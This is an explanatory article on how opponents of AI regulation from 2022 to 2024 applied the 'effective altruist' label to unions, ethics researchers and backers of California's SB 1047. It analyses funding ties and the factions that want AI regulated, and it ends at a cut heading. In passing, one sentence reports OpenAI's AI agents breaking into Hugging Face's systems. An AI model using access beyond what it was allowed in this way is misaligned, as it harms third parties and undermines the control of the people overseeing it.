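# "Effective altruist" as a label for supporters of AI regulation at large

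## What effective altruism is, who else wants AI regulated, and what counts as a tie

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and philanthropic movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and work do the most good. It began in Britain around 2009 and focused mainly on charity for the world's poorest people. Part of the movement later prioritized the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and EA donors paid for much of the early work on that risk.

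Between 2022 and 2026, opponents of AI regulation applied the label "effective altruist" to people outside the movement, including academics who criticize it, unions, parents' groups, Trump-supporting activists and legislators of both parties. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Trump administration took up the attack in September 2026. Some of the targets did have money, staff or founders from the movement, so the label can't be dismissed in every case. Judging whether it fits requires knowing what effective altruism is and having a standard for what connects a person to it.

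### The movement and its money

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the founders as treating charity as a calculation of which causes save the most lives per dollar. The stock example is that mosquito nets are cheap and malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so a donor with a fixed sum does more good buying nets than giving to a local food bank. Adherents reason about careers in the same way, and some "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay.

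Effective altruists took up AI through an argument about future people, known as longtermism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* traces the movement's ideas to Peter Singer's utilitarianism, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and early research on AI's long-term effects at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Longtermists argue, roughly, that people not yet born matter morally and that there may be trillions of them. Human extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as ending the present ones, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large and certain benefit to people now alive. If advanced AI might cause extinction, then AI safety research competes for the same donations as mosquito nets.

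People can dispute the weight this argument gives to future people, the probabilities it uses, or its assumption that anybody knows how to lower them. They can also worry about AI without accepting any of the argument, for example because they think AI may kill people who are alive today.

The effective altruism movement still supports other causes besides AI. The research group Rethink Priorities surveys the movement periodically, and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes the 2024 answers of about 1,850 people. Around 70 percent rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and around 70 percent said the same of global health and poverty. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average 35.0 percent to longtermist causes, 36.6 percent to causes that help people now, and 24.3 percent to animals. The more engaged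 respondents leaned further toward AI. So even when the label "effective altruist" is accurate, it is only a rough guide to whether somebody cares chiefly about AI.

Moss and Sleegers report in *What is the breakdown by religion?*, a page on the movement's online forum, that 70 percent of the same survey's 2,078 respondents leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right, while 11.9 percent were in the center and 7.3 percent were libertarian. Respondents were mostly men (68.8 percent) and White (75 percent), with an average age of 32.4. Without other information, then, an effective altruist is unlikely to be a Trump supporter, though these figures can't establish any particular person's politics.

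It is harder to say how many effective altruists there are, and there is no membership roll against which to check an accusation that someone is one. The 2024 survey drew roughly 40 percent fewer respondents than the 2022 survey. But *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, counted 25 percent more people in its programs in 2025. Neither number measures the whole movement. Moss and Sleegers concede that no one knows its true composition, and they suspect that less engaged people are less likely to answer the survey.

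The money is easier to trace. Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began making AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and that it and the couple have given over $4 billion in total. MIT Technology Review reported that $260 million of Coefficient Giving's grants had gone to work on risks from advanced AI by 2022. Global health receives much more. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new pledges that bring the total to $4.5 billion over three years for programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

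The movement briefly had a second large donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. He also set up the political action committee that spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, the movement's first candidate for Congress, who lost an Oregon primary in 2022. Bankman-Fried's donations ended when his exchange, FTX, collapsed the same year.

Newer money comes from the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of AI safety funding, and suspects that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. These ties to the industry are hard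 to reconcile with any picture of EA as a movement of outsiders who want it to fail.

### Who else wants AI regulated

Most supporters of AI rules came to the subject by routes other than effective altruism. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) is a convenient guide to the different groups. It comes from the Higher Ground Institute, where Kate Gage is executive director. The institute works with progressives, and its *HGI AI Resource Guide* (2026), from its "Progressive AI Lab", answers questions from campaign managers and organizers. *The AI factions* is therefore a second-hand source on what conservatives want.

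Gage sorts the field into six factions. The Tech Right, centered on venture capitalists, believes that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and wants one federal law to override state laws. AI Safety holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on the leading developers. The other four are AI Ethics, the AI Populists (progressives who object less to the technology than to who controls it), the MAGA Populists, and the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills. Coefficient Giving belongs to the AI Safety faction, but others in that faction, around MIRI, want to shut down advanced AI development altogether and quarrel with Coefficient and Anthropic for wanting less.

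AI ethics researchers want rules against harms that AI systems already cause, above all bias and discrimination. Several are severe critics of EA. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. Civil-rights groups are also concerned about discrimination. Consumer advocates have mostly looked to the states for protection. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that these advocates had spent years pushing for state rules before President Trump signed an order against such rules in December 2025.

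Child-safety groups want companies to answer for what their products do to minors. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, describes a disagreement over the remedy. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us favor a legal duty of care and age checks, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups regard age checks as an ID checkpoint for the internet. State officials have acted on the same worry under existing laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

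Unions have no common demand. Screen actors and writers want consent and payment when companies train AI on their work. Two unions of teachers and professors help fund the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that campaigns against candidates close to the AI industry. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, and resist calls for a moratorium. Gage notes that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought them to a single position.

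Populist conservatives want to curb large technology companies and protect children, and they oppose federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. Legislators in both parties also oppose preemption, and some have other goals too. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian lawmakers on the right against AI surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

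These groups often use the same word to mean different things. In Gage's glossary, "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and child safety to the MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right takes it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to shut out competitors. Campaign-finance trackers have the same problem. One sorts committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and Gage objects that the second category puts teachers' unions together with Anthropic's money. When everyone on one side of a bill is for "safety", it is easy to treat them all as members of the faction that uses the word to mean extinction risk.

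### Five grades of tie

People who dispute whether a group "is EA" often agree about the facts but disagree about how strong a connection must be to count, so it helps to grade connections, starting with the closest.

1. Self-identification: the person or group uses the name. EA Funds, which launched a fund for AI work in 2026, has it in its title.
2. Work for an EA organization. Julia Wise was community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A job can be just a job, so employment alone says less about belief than a declaration does.
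3. Direct funding. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports.
4. Indirect funding, where the money passes through somebody else's hands. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from Coefficient.
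5. A shared policy position only. Justen observes that Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. If effective altruists stood there too, that agreement by itself would be a tie of this lowest grade.

The order is rough, because a grant that pays for a whole organization may matter more than a junior job someone left ten years ago.

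Whether Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is an EA organization depends on which ties count. Scribner writes that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, so it isn't one if the test is how its leaders describe themselves. It is one if ties among early staff and funders count, since *Time* magazine found deep EA ties there. If direct funding counts, its rival OpenAI is an EA organization, because Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman have since given $25 million to the Leading the Future network, whose super PACs campaign on the Tech Right's side.

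The lowest grade of tie, a shared belief, is too broad to distinguish effective altruists from other people. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If sharing that belief makes a person an effective altruist, most Americans qualify. Critics can also draw a false conclusion from sound evidence when they treat one grade of tie as another, for example by finding a grant two steps removed and calling the recipient an effective altruist.

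### Funding and control

A grant shows that a funder liked a group's work or plans enough to pay for them, but not who decides what the group says about a bill. Coefficient Giving was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing. In 2022 it also divided $150 million among organizations, including the Gates Foundation, for them to grant to others, and few people would conclude from this that it runs the Gates Foundation. A donation is equally weak evidence of the donor's beliefs. MIT Technology Review found the investor Peter Thiel's foundation on MIRI's list of donors, for example.

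Evidence of control would include a right to appoint or remove the group's leaders, a common board or staff, grant terms that set the group's position, or correspondence in which the funder tells it how to act on a particular bill. Dependence counts as well, since a group that would close without one donor has reason to anticipate that donor's wishes. GiveWell (2017) says that it and Coefficient have separate finances, staff and governing bodies, that each decides how to allocate its own resources, and that Coefficient and Good Ventures may cover no more than 20 percent of GiveWell's operating costs.

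Good Ventures and Coefficient have much closer ties. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and its two donors co-founded Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as "outsourced staff" for the couple's foundation for most of its history. At least for those years, it is mostly fair to refer to one when discussing the other's decisions.

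Other arrangements fall in between. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to start new AI safety initiatives, and a funder that recruits founders has more say in what a group becomes than one that responds to an application. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time. The seat gave him influence, though not a majority, and is stronger evidence of a tie than the grant. Nothing in OpenAI's later politics suggests that the influence lasted.

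A funder can still shape a field without giving anyone an order. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and by some definitions a longtermist himself, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders with "a very particular ideology" select, perhaps unconsciously, for ideas they like, and that researchers who want to advance learn to speak the language. If Kemp is right, every grantee may be sincere and the debate will still tilt toward the funders' views, because people who agreed with them could hire staff and others could not. That is a good reason to publish who pays for policy work. But funding affects how widely a group is heard; it doesn't justify treating the group's opinions as the funder's, still less extending the charge to organizations that never took the money.

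Any use of the label in a fight over a bill therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it was accurate, which depends on the grade of tie the labeller could document for that person or group at that date. The second is whether it was relevant to the bill. A tie is relevant if it helps explain why a clause is there or who gains from it, or if it shows that supporters who looked independent have the same funder. But a duty to report serious incidents places the same burden on a developer whoever funded the campaign for it, so even an accurate label can be irrelevant. A false label can also draw attention away from a backer who has a real interest in the bill.

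## 2022 to 2023: the label reaches AI ethics researchers

Opponents of regulation grouped AI ethics researchers with effective altruists, even though several of the researchers publicly attacked the movement in 2022 and 2023. They mostly did this by calling both groups "doomers", a hostile name for people who think AI may cause human extinction. The ethics researchers themselves helped turn "effective altruist" into an accusation during those two years.

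### How the name became an accusation

Critics disliked effective altruism before it had a scandal. *Defective Altruism*, a left-wing critique published in Current Affairs in September 2022, called the name self-righteous and said the philosophy had nothing to offer movements for global justice. A complaint about self-righteousness would be unlikely to turn a legislator against a bill.

FTX collapsed two months later, and the name began to suggest dishonest money. In November 2023 a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. His crime doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous, but because he had funded some AI safety work, it gave people a reason to stop listening to warnings about AI. Less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, Timnit Gebru pointed out in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning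 conference, was still advertising sponsorship from FTX's charity and $100,000 in prizes. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described concern about AI risk as a cult and named Bankman-Fried among its wealthy donors in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the site of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* added a suggestion of hidden influence. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in Congress and federal agencies. The three senators leading AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that spring to the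 RAND Corporation, a think tank, and $97 million in two earlier grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The most damaging item was an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, circulated a proposal to require companies to get licenses for advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final.

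Politico documented direct funding, and in Alstott's case a good deal more, but it had less evidence of control. Open Philanthropy told Politico that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and Horizon's director denied selecting people for their belief in long-term risk. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also asked for ideological diversity. One of the three fellows, in Senator Todd Young's office, worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The reporting justified demands for disclosure but didn't show that Open Philanthropy was writing the senators' bills.

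The OpenAI crisis alarmed investors more than legislators. On November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a British EA charity. Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists would wreck a valuable company for the sake of a theory. That impression largely persisted even though the board had given a different reason and the other two votes came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and from Adam D'Angelo, whose known link to EA was a seat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company.

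### What the ethics researchers held against EA

AI ethics researchers took part in these events only as critics. The criticism of the EA network in Politico came mainly from two of them, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both feared that talk of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention. Venkatasubramanian called the EA focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction".

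Gebru argued in WIRED that effective altruists were speeding AI up, which is nearly the reverse of Andreessen's complaint about them. She wrote that EA donors believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably inevitable and fund efforts to make it beneficial. In her account, the money supports companies and university groups that pursue AGI in the name of safety, and each release prompts rivals to build something larger, as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did. She argued that this harms marginalized people, for example through hateful text, disinformation and images that reinforce stereotypes.

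Her evidence of a connection to EA is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, she wrote, from Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. For OpenAI, she relied on two early backers, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who had spoken at EA conferences, and on Musk's remark that longtermism was close to his own philosophy. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which she didn't mention, would have been stronger evidence.

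Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, then widened the criticism with the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan explains the less familiar terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human beings, and extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning. At Truthdig's live event *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as a convenience, because so many people in the joint paper with Gebru had links to several of these movements that naming every movement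 each time was unmanageable.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history, and it is the stronger of the two because an idea's origins don't settle whether it is right. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose but can't adequately test one that is supposed to do everything, so nobody could check a promise of "safe AGI". Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

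In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, published a more measured critique, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organization takes long-term risks seriously, and they object mainly to how longtermists weigh them. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, then lowering its probability by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, more than most hospitals or civil-rights laws can offer. Müller and Spielkamp answer that such probabilities are guesses. Anyone can estimate the probability of heads by tossing a coin repeatedly, but the figures for AGI come from asking experts about something that has never happened.

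They suspect that the method also favors dangers that are easy to model. Human-rights violations might erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat, but longtermists pay far less attention to this path to collapse than to misaligned AI. They also object that longtermists treat AGI as inevitable, so the public never gets to ask whether anyone should build it, and that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They think both longtermism and effective altruism suited Silicon Valley and the political activity of the Trump administration.

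### Where the two camps' demands met

The camps' disagreement over priorities produced different demands, though some of them would fit in the same bill.

| Issue | People and groups concerned with catastrophic risk | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for advanced AI | Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended them | Raji expected them to entrench the largest companies |
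| Halting development | Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite pause | Gebru wanted nobody to build AGI; Torres supported a moratorium |
| Making systems safe | Research on aligning general systems with human values | Systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test |
| Paperwork for developers | Reporting requirements for the most capable models | Assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights |
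| Bias, privacy, copyright, misinformation | Seldom the priority, though some CSET researchers studied present harms | The main reason to regulate |

The two groups overlapped most in wanting to stop AGI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Gebru attacked the letter as fearmongering, although she too wanted work on AGI to stop, and Brennan notes that the moratorium Torres favored might be permanent. The groups disagreed about the danger. Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone, while Gebru thought frightening talk about it helped the companies selling AI.

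Licensing divided the two sides most sharply. Raji argued that only a few companies could comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would burden exactly those companies and leave alone start-ups with less dangerous systems. So both sides said they wanted the largest companies to carry the burden. A high threshold would spare a small company, but only until it tried to build a frontier model, when Raji's objection would apply. People on the AI safety side also disagreed with each other about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

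The documentation requirements are easier to combine. A developer that must report dangerous capabilities and one that must assess effects on people's rights both have to examine a system and record what they find. A legislator could write both duties into one law without asking either camp to change its mind.

Sharing positions like these is the weakest kind of tie to EA, and there is little sign that ethics researchers like Gebru have a stronger one. Solana, who was unsympathetic to Gebru, wrote in the column *Robots are Racist* that the MacArthur, Rockefeller and Ford foundations back her institute.

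### One list of enemies

In his a16z essay of June 2023, Andreessen answers the fear that AI will kill everyone separately from the fear that it will spread hate speech and misinformation, and he remarks that people with the first fear resented the attention going to the second. Yet he calls both groups doomers, along with people who expect mass unemployment. He also describes "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" as a single profession whose members are "paid to be doomers". He assigns the term "AI alignment" to people worried about social harms, although AI safety researchers had long used it for their own work, and AlgorithmWatch applies it to the research that Open Philanthropy funds.

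A reader can judge his answers to the separate fears on their merits. His remark about pay is worse, because it treats different jobs as if they were the same. Someone paid to study a harm may be tempted to exaggerate it, but that pay gives a specialist in biased hiring software no reason to predict extinction.

That October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety (the policing of abuse on online platforms), tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and the limits of growth.

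Andreessen presents all twelve terms as "varying names" for one "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades. He also thinks that many of the ideas derive from Communism and that the people who hold them suffer from resentment. The manifesto places the existential-risk camp in the same campaign as two of its critics: Gebru, who had accused that camp of neglecting people whom AI was already harming, and AlgorithmWatch, which would later accuse it of ignoring environmental damage. If the terms are only names for the same thing, such disputes can't count as evidence against grouping them.

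Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list would be fair as a catalog of things that slow technology, since concern for any of the twelve can do that. But he describes a campaign, which requires people who cooperate, and he doesn't name any. In the same section he also counts regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among his enemies. Raji feared that licensing would lead to these, so on that question Raji and Andreessen were on the same side, against Alstott and Matheny.

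Journalists noticed the overreach at the time. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) says Andreessen had a powerful argument about the harm of slowing innovation but spoiled it with a "literal enemies list". A columnist at Fortune (2023) sympathized with his wish to hit back at extreme critics of technology, but thought he had attacked every position between theirs and his own. In the columnist's view, risk management and tech ethics can help steer technological progress without opposing it.

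The manifesto never mentions effective altruism. It is hard to find cases from these two years of an opponent of regulation calling an AI ethics researcher an effective altruist. Somebody may well have done it on social media, but the best documented example of lumping the groups together is Andreessen's, and he used the word "doomer". Another insult was "decel", short for decelerationist, and the manifesto lists "deceleration" among its enemies. Neither word is quite a synonym for "effective altruist". "Decel" describes what a person wants, and it is partly accurate for Gebru, who wants AGI stopped. "Doomer" in its usual sense is wrong for a researcher who regards talk of extinction as a distraction.

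This weakens the claim that the EA label had already spread to the ethics researchers by 2023. Opponents had grouped them with effective altruists in a larger hostile category, which is a looser conflation than calling them members of the movement. Applying the label itself took a second step. Anyone who used "doomer" and "effective altruist" interchangeably would call an ethicist an effective altruist without checking who funded their work.

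Hostile writers could distinguish the camps when they wanted to. In a column that Pirate Wires (2023) published on April 6, six months before the manifesto, Mike Solana was contemptuous of Gebru and alarmed by Yudkowsky, who had just argued for bombing rogue data centers if necessary. But Solana never treated them as allies. He credited Yudkowsky with having written about AI risk more cogently than almost anyone, described Gebru's attacks on him, and observed that both ostensibly wanted the moratorium that the open letter demanded. He found their shared demand funny and didn't take it as proof of a common movement.

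### Whether "TESCREAL" was a conflation too

TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's list of ideologies, grouped Andreessen with Yudkowsky, even though Andreessen regards deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder and Yudkowsky wants AI research halted. Prospect used the term to explain "doomers" and accelerationists together. The critic Molly White paired just two movements in *Effective obfuscation*, where she argued that effective altruism and effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, both assume that a super-powerful AGI is near and so distract people from exploited labor and algorithmic bias. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the word TESCREAL. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) reports that his Twitter profile included "TESCREAList" for a while.

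Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as voting and the right to criticize rulers, an outsider would notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world and minds descended from ours to settle the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the main dispute is factual, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would prioritize that risk, whatever they thought of longtermist philosophy.

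Solana complains more bluntly that Gebru portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. Torres's answer is that Yudkowsky does want superintelligence eventually, once researchers know how to make it share human values, so he and the accelerationists disagree more about timing and safeguards than about the goal. Torres also denies having said that the seven movements are identical or that every effective altruist is a TESCREAList. Torres's test is whether a person wants posthuman beings to replace or transform humanity, and people who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't meet it.

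With that test, the term is defensible as intellectual history. It is a poor guide to politics, because legislators have to decide what companies may build now, and the "doomers" and the accelerationists disagree about that. The acronym also includes all of effective altruism, so a reader who hasn't seen Torres's test will naturally count people who donate to fight malaria. Still, Gebru and Torres offered evidence that Andreessen's list lacks, because they could point to named people and shared offices, such as the space that Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. That is good evidence that the two institutions were close, but much weaker evidence of what any particular effective altruist believes.

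## 2024: unions, women's groups and actors behind California's SB 1047

In 2024 some opponents of AI regulation attacked California's SB 1047 as a project of effective altruism. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February. By September its backers included five labor organizations, the National Organization for Women, a parents' group, more than 180 artists and many AI safety groups. The label fit some of these backers, but how many depends on what counts as a tie to effective altruism and on which list of supporters one uses.

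### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered frontier AI models, so it did not apply to most companies. Fortune (2024) reported that it applied to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). A model also had to exceed a computing power threshold, initially 10^26 operations. Encode Justice, one of the groups behind the bill, told legislators that no model of that size was yet public.

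According to the official analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the final text required a developer to protect a model against intruders, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol before training it. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

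The bill also protected employees who reported violations, made operators of large computing clusters check who their biggest customers were, and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It contained nothing about discrimination, copyright or the copying of actors' voices.

### The evidence for the label

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, summed up the charge as "EA just doing EA things." The best evidence for it is the role of the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of SB 1047's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that formally propose a bill and work for its passage. The center had funding from Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 it had organized a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This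 tie to effective altruism helps explain why the bill's main clauses deal with catastrophe.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and calls the bill's AI safety supporters "our side", recalled that someone had once asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took her explanation seriously. He also cited a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Together, these accounts make it likely that people in or near the effective altruism movement brought the subject to Wiener's attention, but they don't show that effective altruists wrote the bill.

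The other two sponsors are harder to fit into Tan's account. Alexander writes that Economic Security California Action, which the Senate listed as Economic Security Project Action, "isn't part of our conspiracy". He describes it as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that came up with CalCompute, and supposes somebody made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups' in one bill. The group's arguments support him. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1047*, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms need, and it defended a clause in the early text against price discrimination. Its director, Teri Olle, complained of Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power" in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The other sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth organization that teenagers had founded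 to give young people a say over AI.

So effective altruism helps explain the safety duties and does nothing to explain CalCompute, which came from a group that worried about monopoly.

When the bill was later vetoed, Wiener did not mention effective altruism in his response. He called the veto a setback for anyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations" and argued that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener is a leading advocate of building more housing, and Open Philanthropy was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY campaign. An opponent could use that to connect him to the movement, but the same reasoning would make effective altruists of many California politicians who have never thought about AI.

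### Forty-three supporters, sorted

The Senate's last analysis of the bill, dated October 2024, names 43 organizations in support, including the three sponsors. The sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published their own list in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) on the day of the veto. It names 11 other coalition members and looks very different from the Senate's list.

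| Kind of organization | Senate analysis | Sponsors' release |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | 1 | 5 |
| Women's groups | 0 | 1 |
| Child or family groups | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety groups | 14 | 0 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 3 |
| Other | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 11 |

The 14 AI safety groups on the Senate's list are the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, FAR AI, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Apart Research, Nonlinear, Safe AI Future, the Kira Center, the Civic AI Security Program, the training program ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The only union is a district council of the Iron Workers. The "other" row consists of two of the sponsors (Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action), the Latino Community Foundation, the activist group Indivisible CA StateStrong, the Los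 Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, the Foresight Institute, and ForHumanity.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting Encode Justice and the Foresight Institute as AI safety groups would raise the total from 14 of 43 to 16. The count of 11 for the release excludes Anthropic, which had said only that the bill was good on balance, and Accountable Tech, which ran a petition for it.

How many of the 43 organizations were "EA" depends on which ties to effective altruism count. In the next table, the low count includes only the clearest cases, and the high count also includes the doubtful ones. The table leaves out employment because that tie applies only to people.

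| Tie required | Low count | High count | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification, judged by the group's name | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Direct funding | 1 | 14 | 2% to 33% |
| Direct or indirect funding | 2 | 35 | 5% to 81% |
| Shared position on the bill | 43 | 43 | 100% |

The low count for direct funding includes only Redwood Research, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The high count assumes that all 14 AI safety groups had EA money. Many of them probably did, because Open Philanthropy was the largest EA-linked funder in their field, so the true figure is likely well above the low count. For indirect funding, the low count also includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, because the grants went to the center rather than to the fund. The high count of 35 assumes that each of the 21 companies and investors also had a direct or indirect backer with EA money. That is possible for a start-up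 that builds AI tools, but less likely for White Space Marketing Group.

Judged by funding, Tan's remark could fairly describe up to about a third of the registered supporters, a substantial share, or more if one guesses about the companies. It is true of all the supporters only if agreeing about the bill is enough to make a group EA. The count also gives a student club the same weight as a council of unions, so it shows little about which supporters had influence.

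### Why the lists disagree

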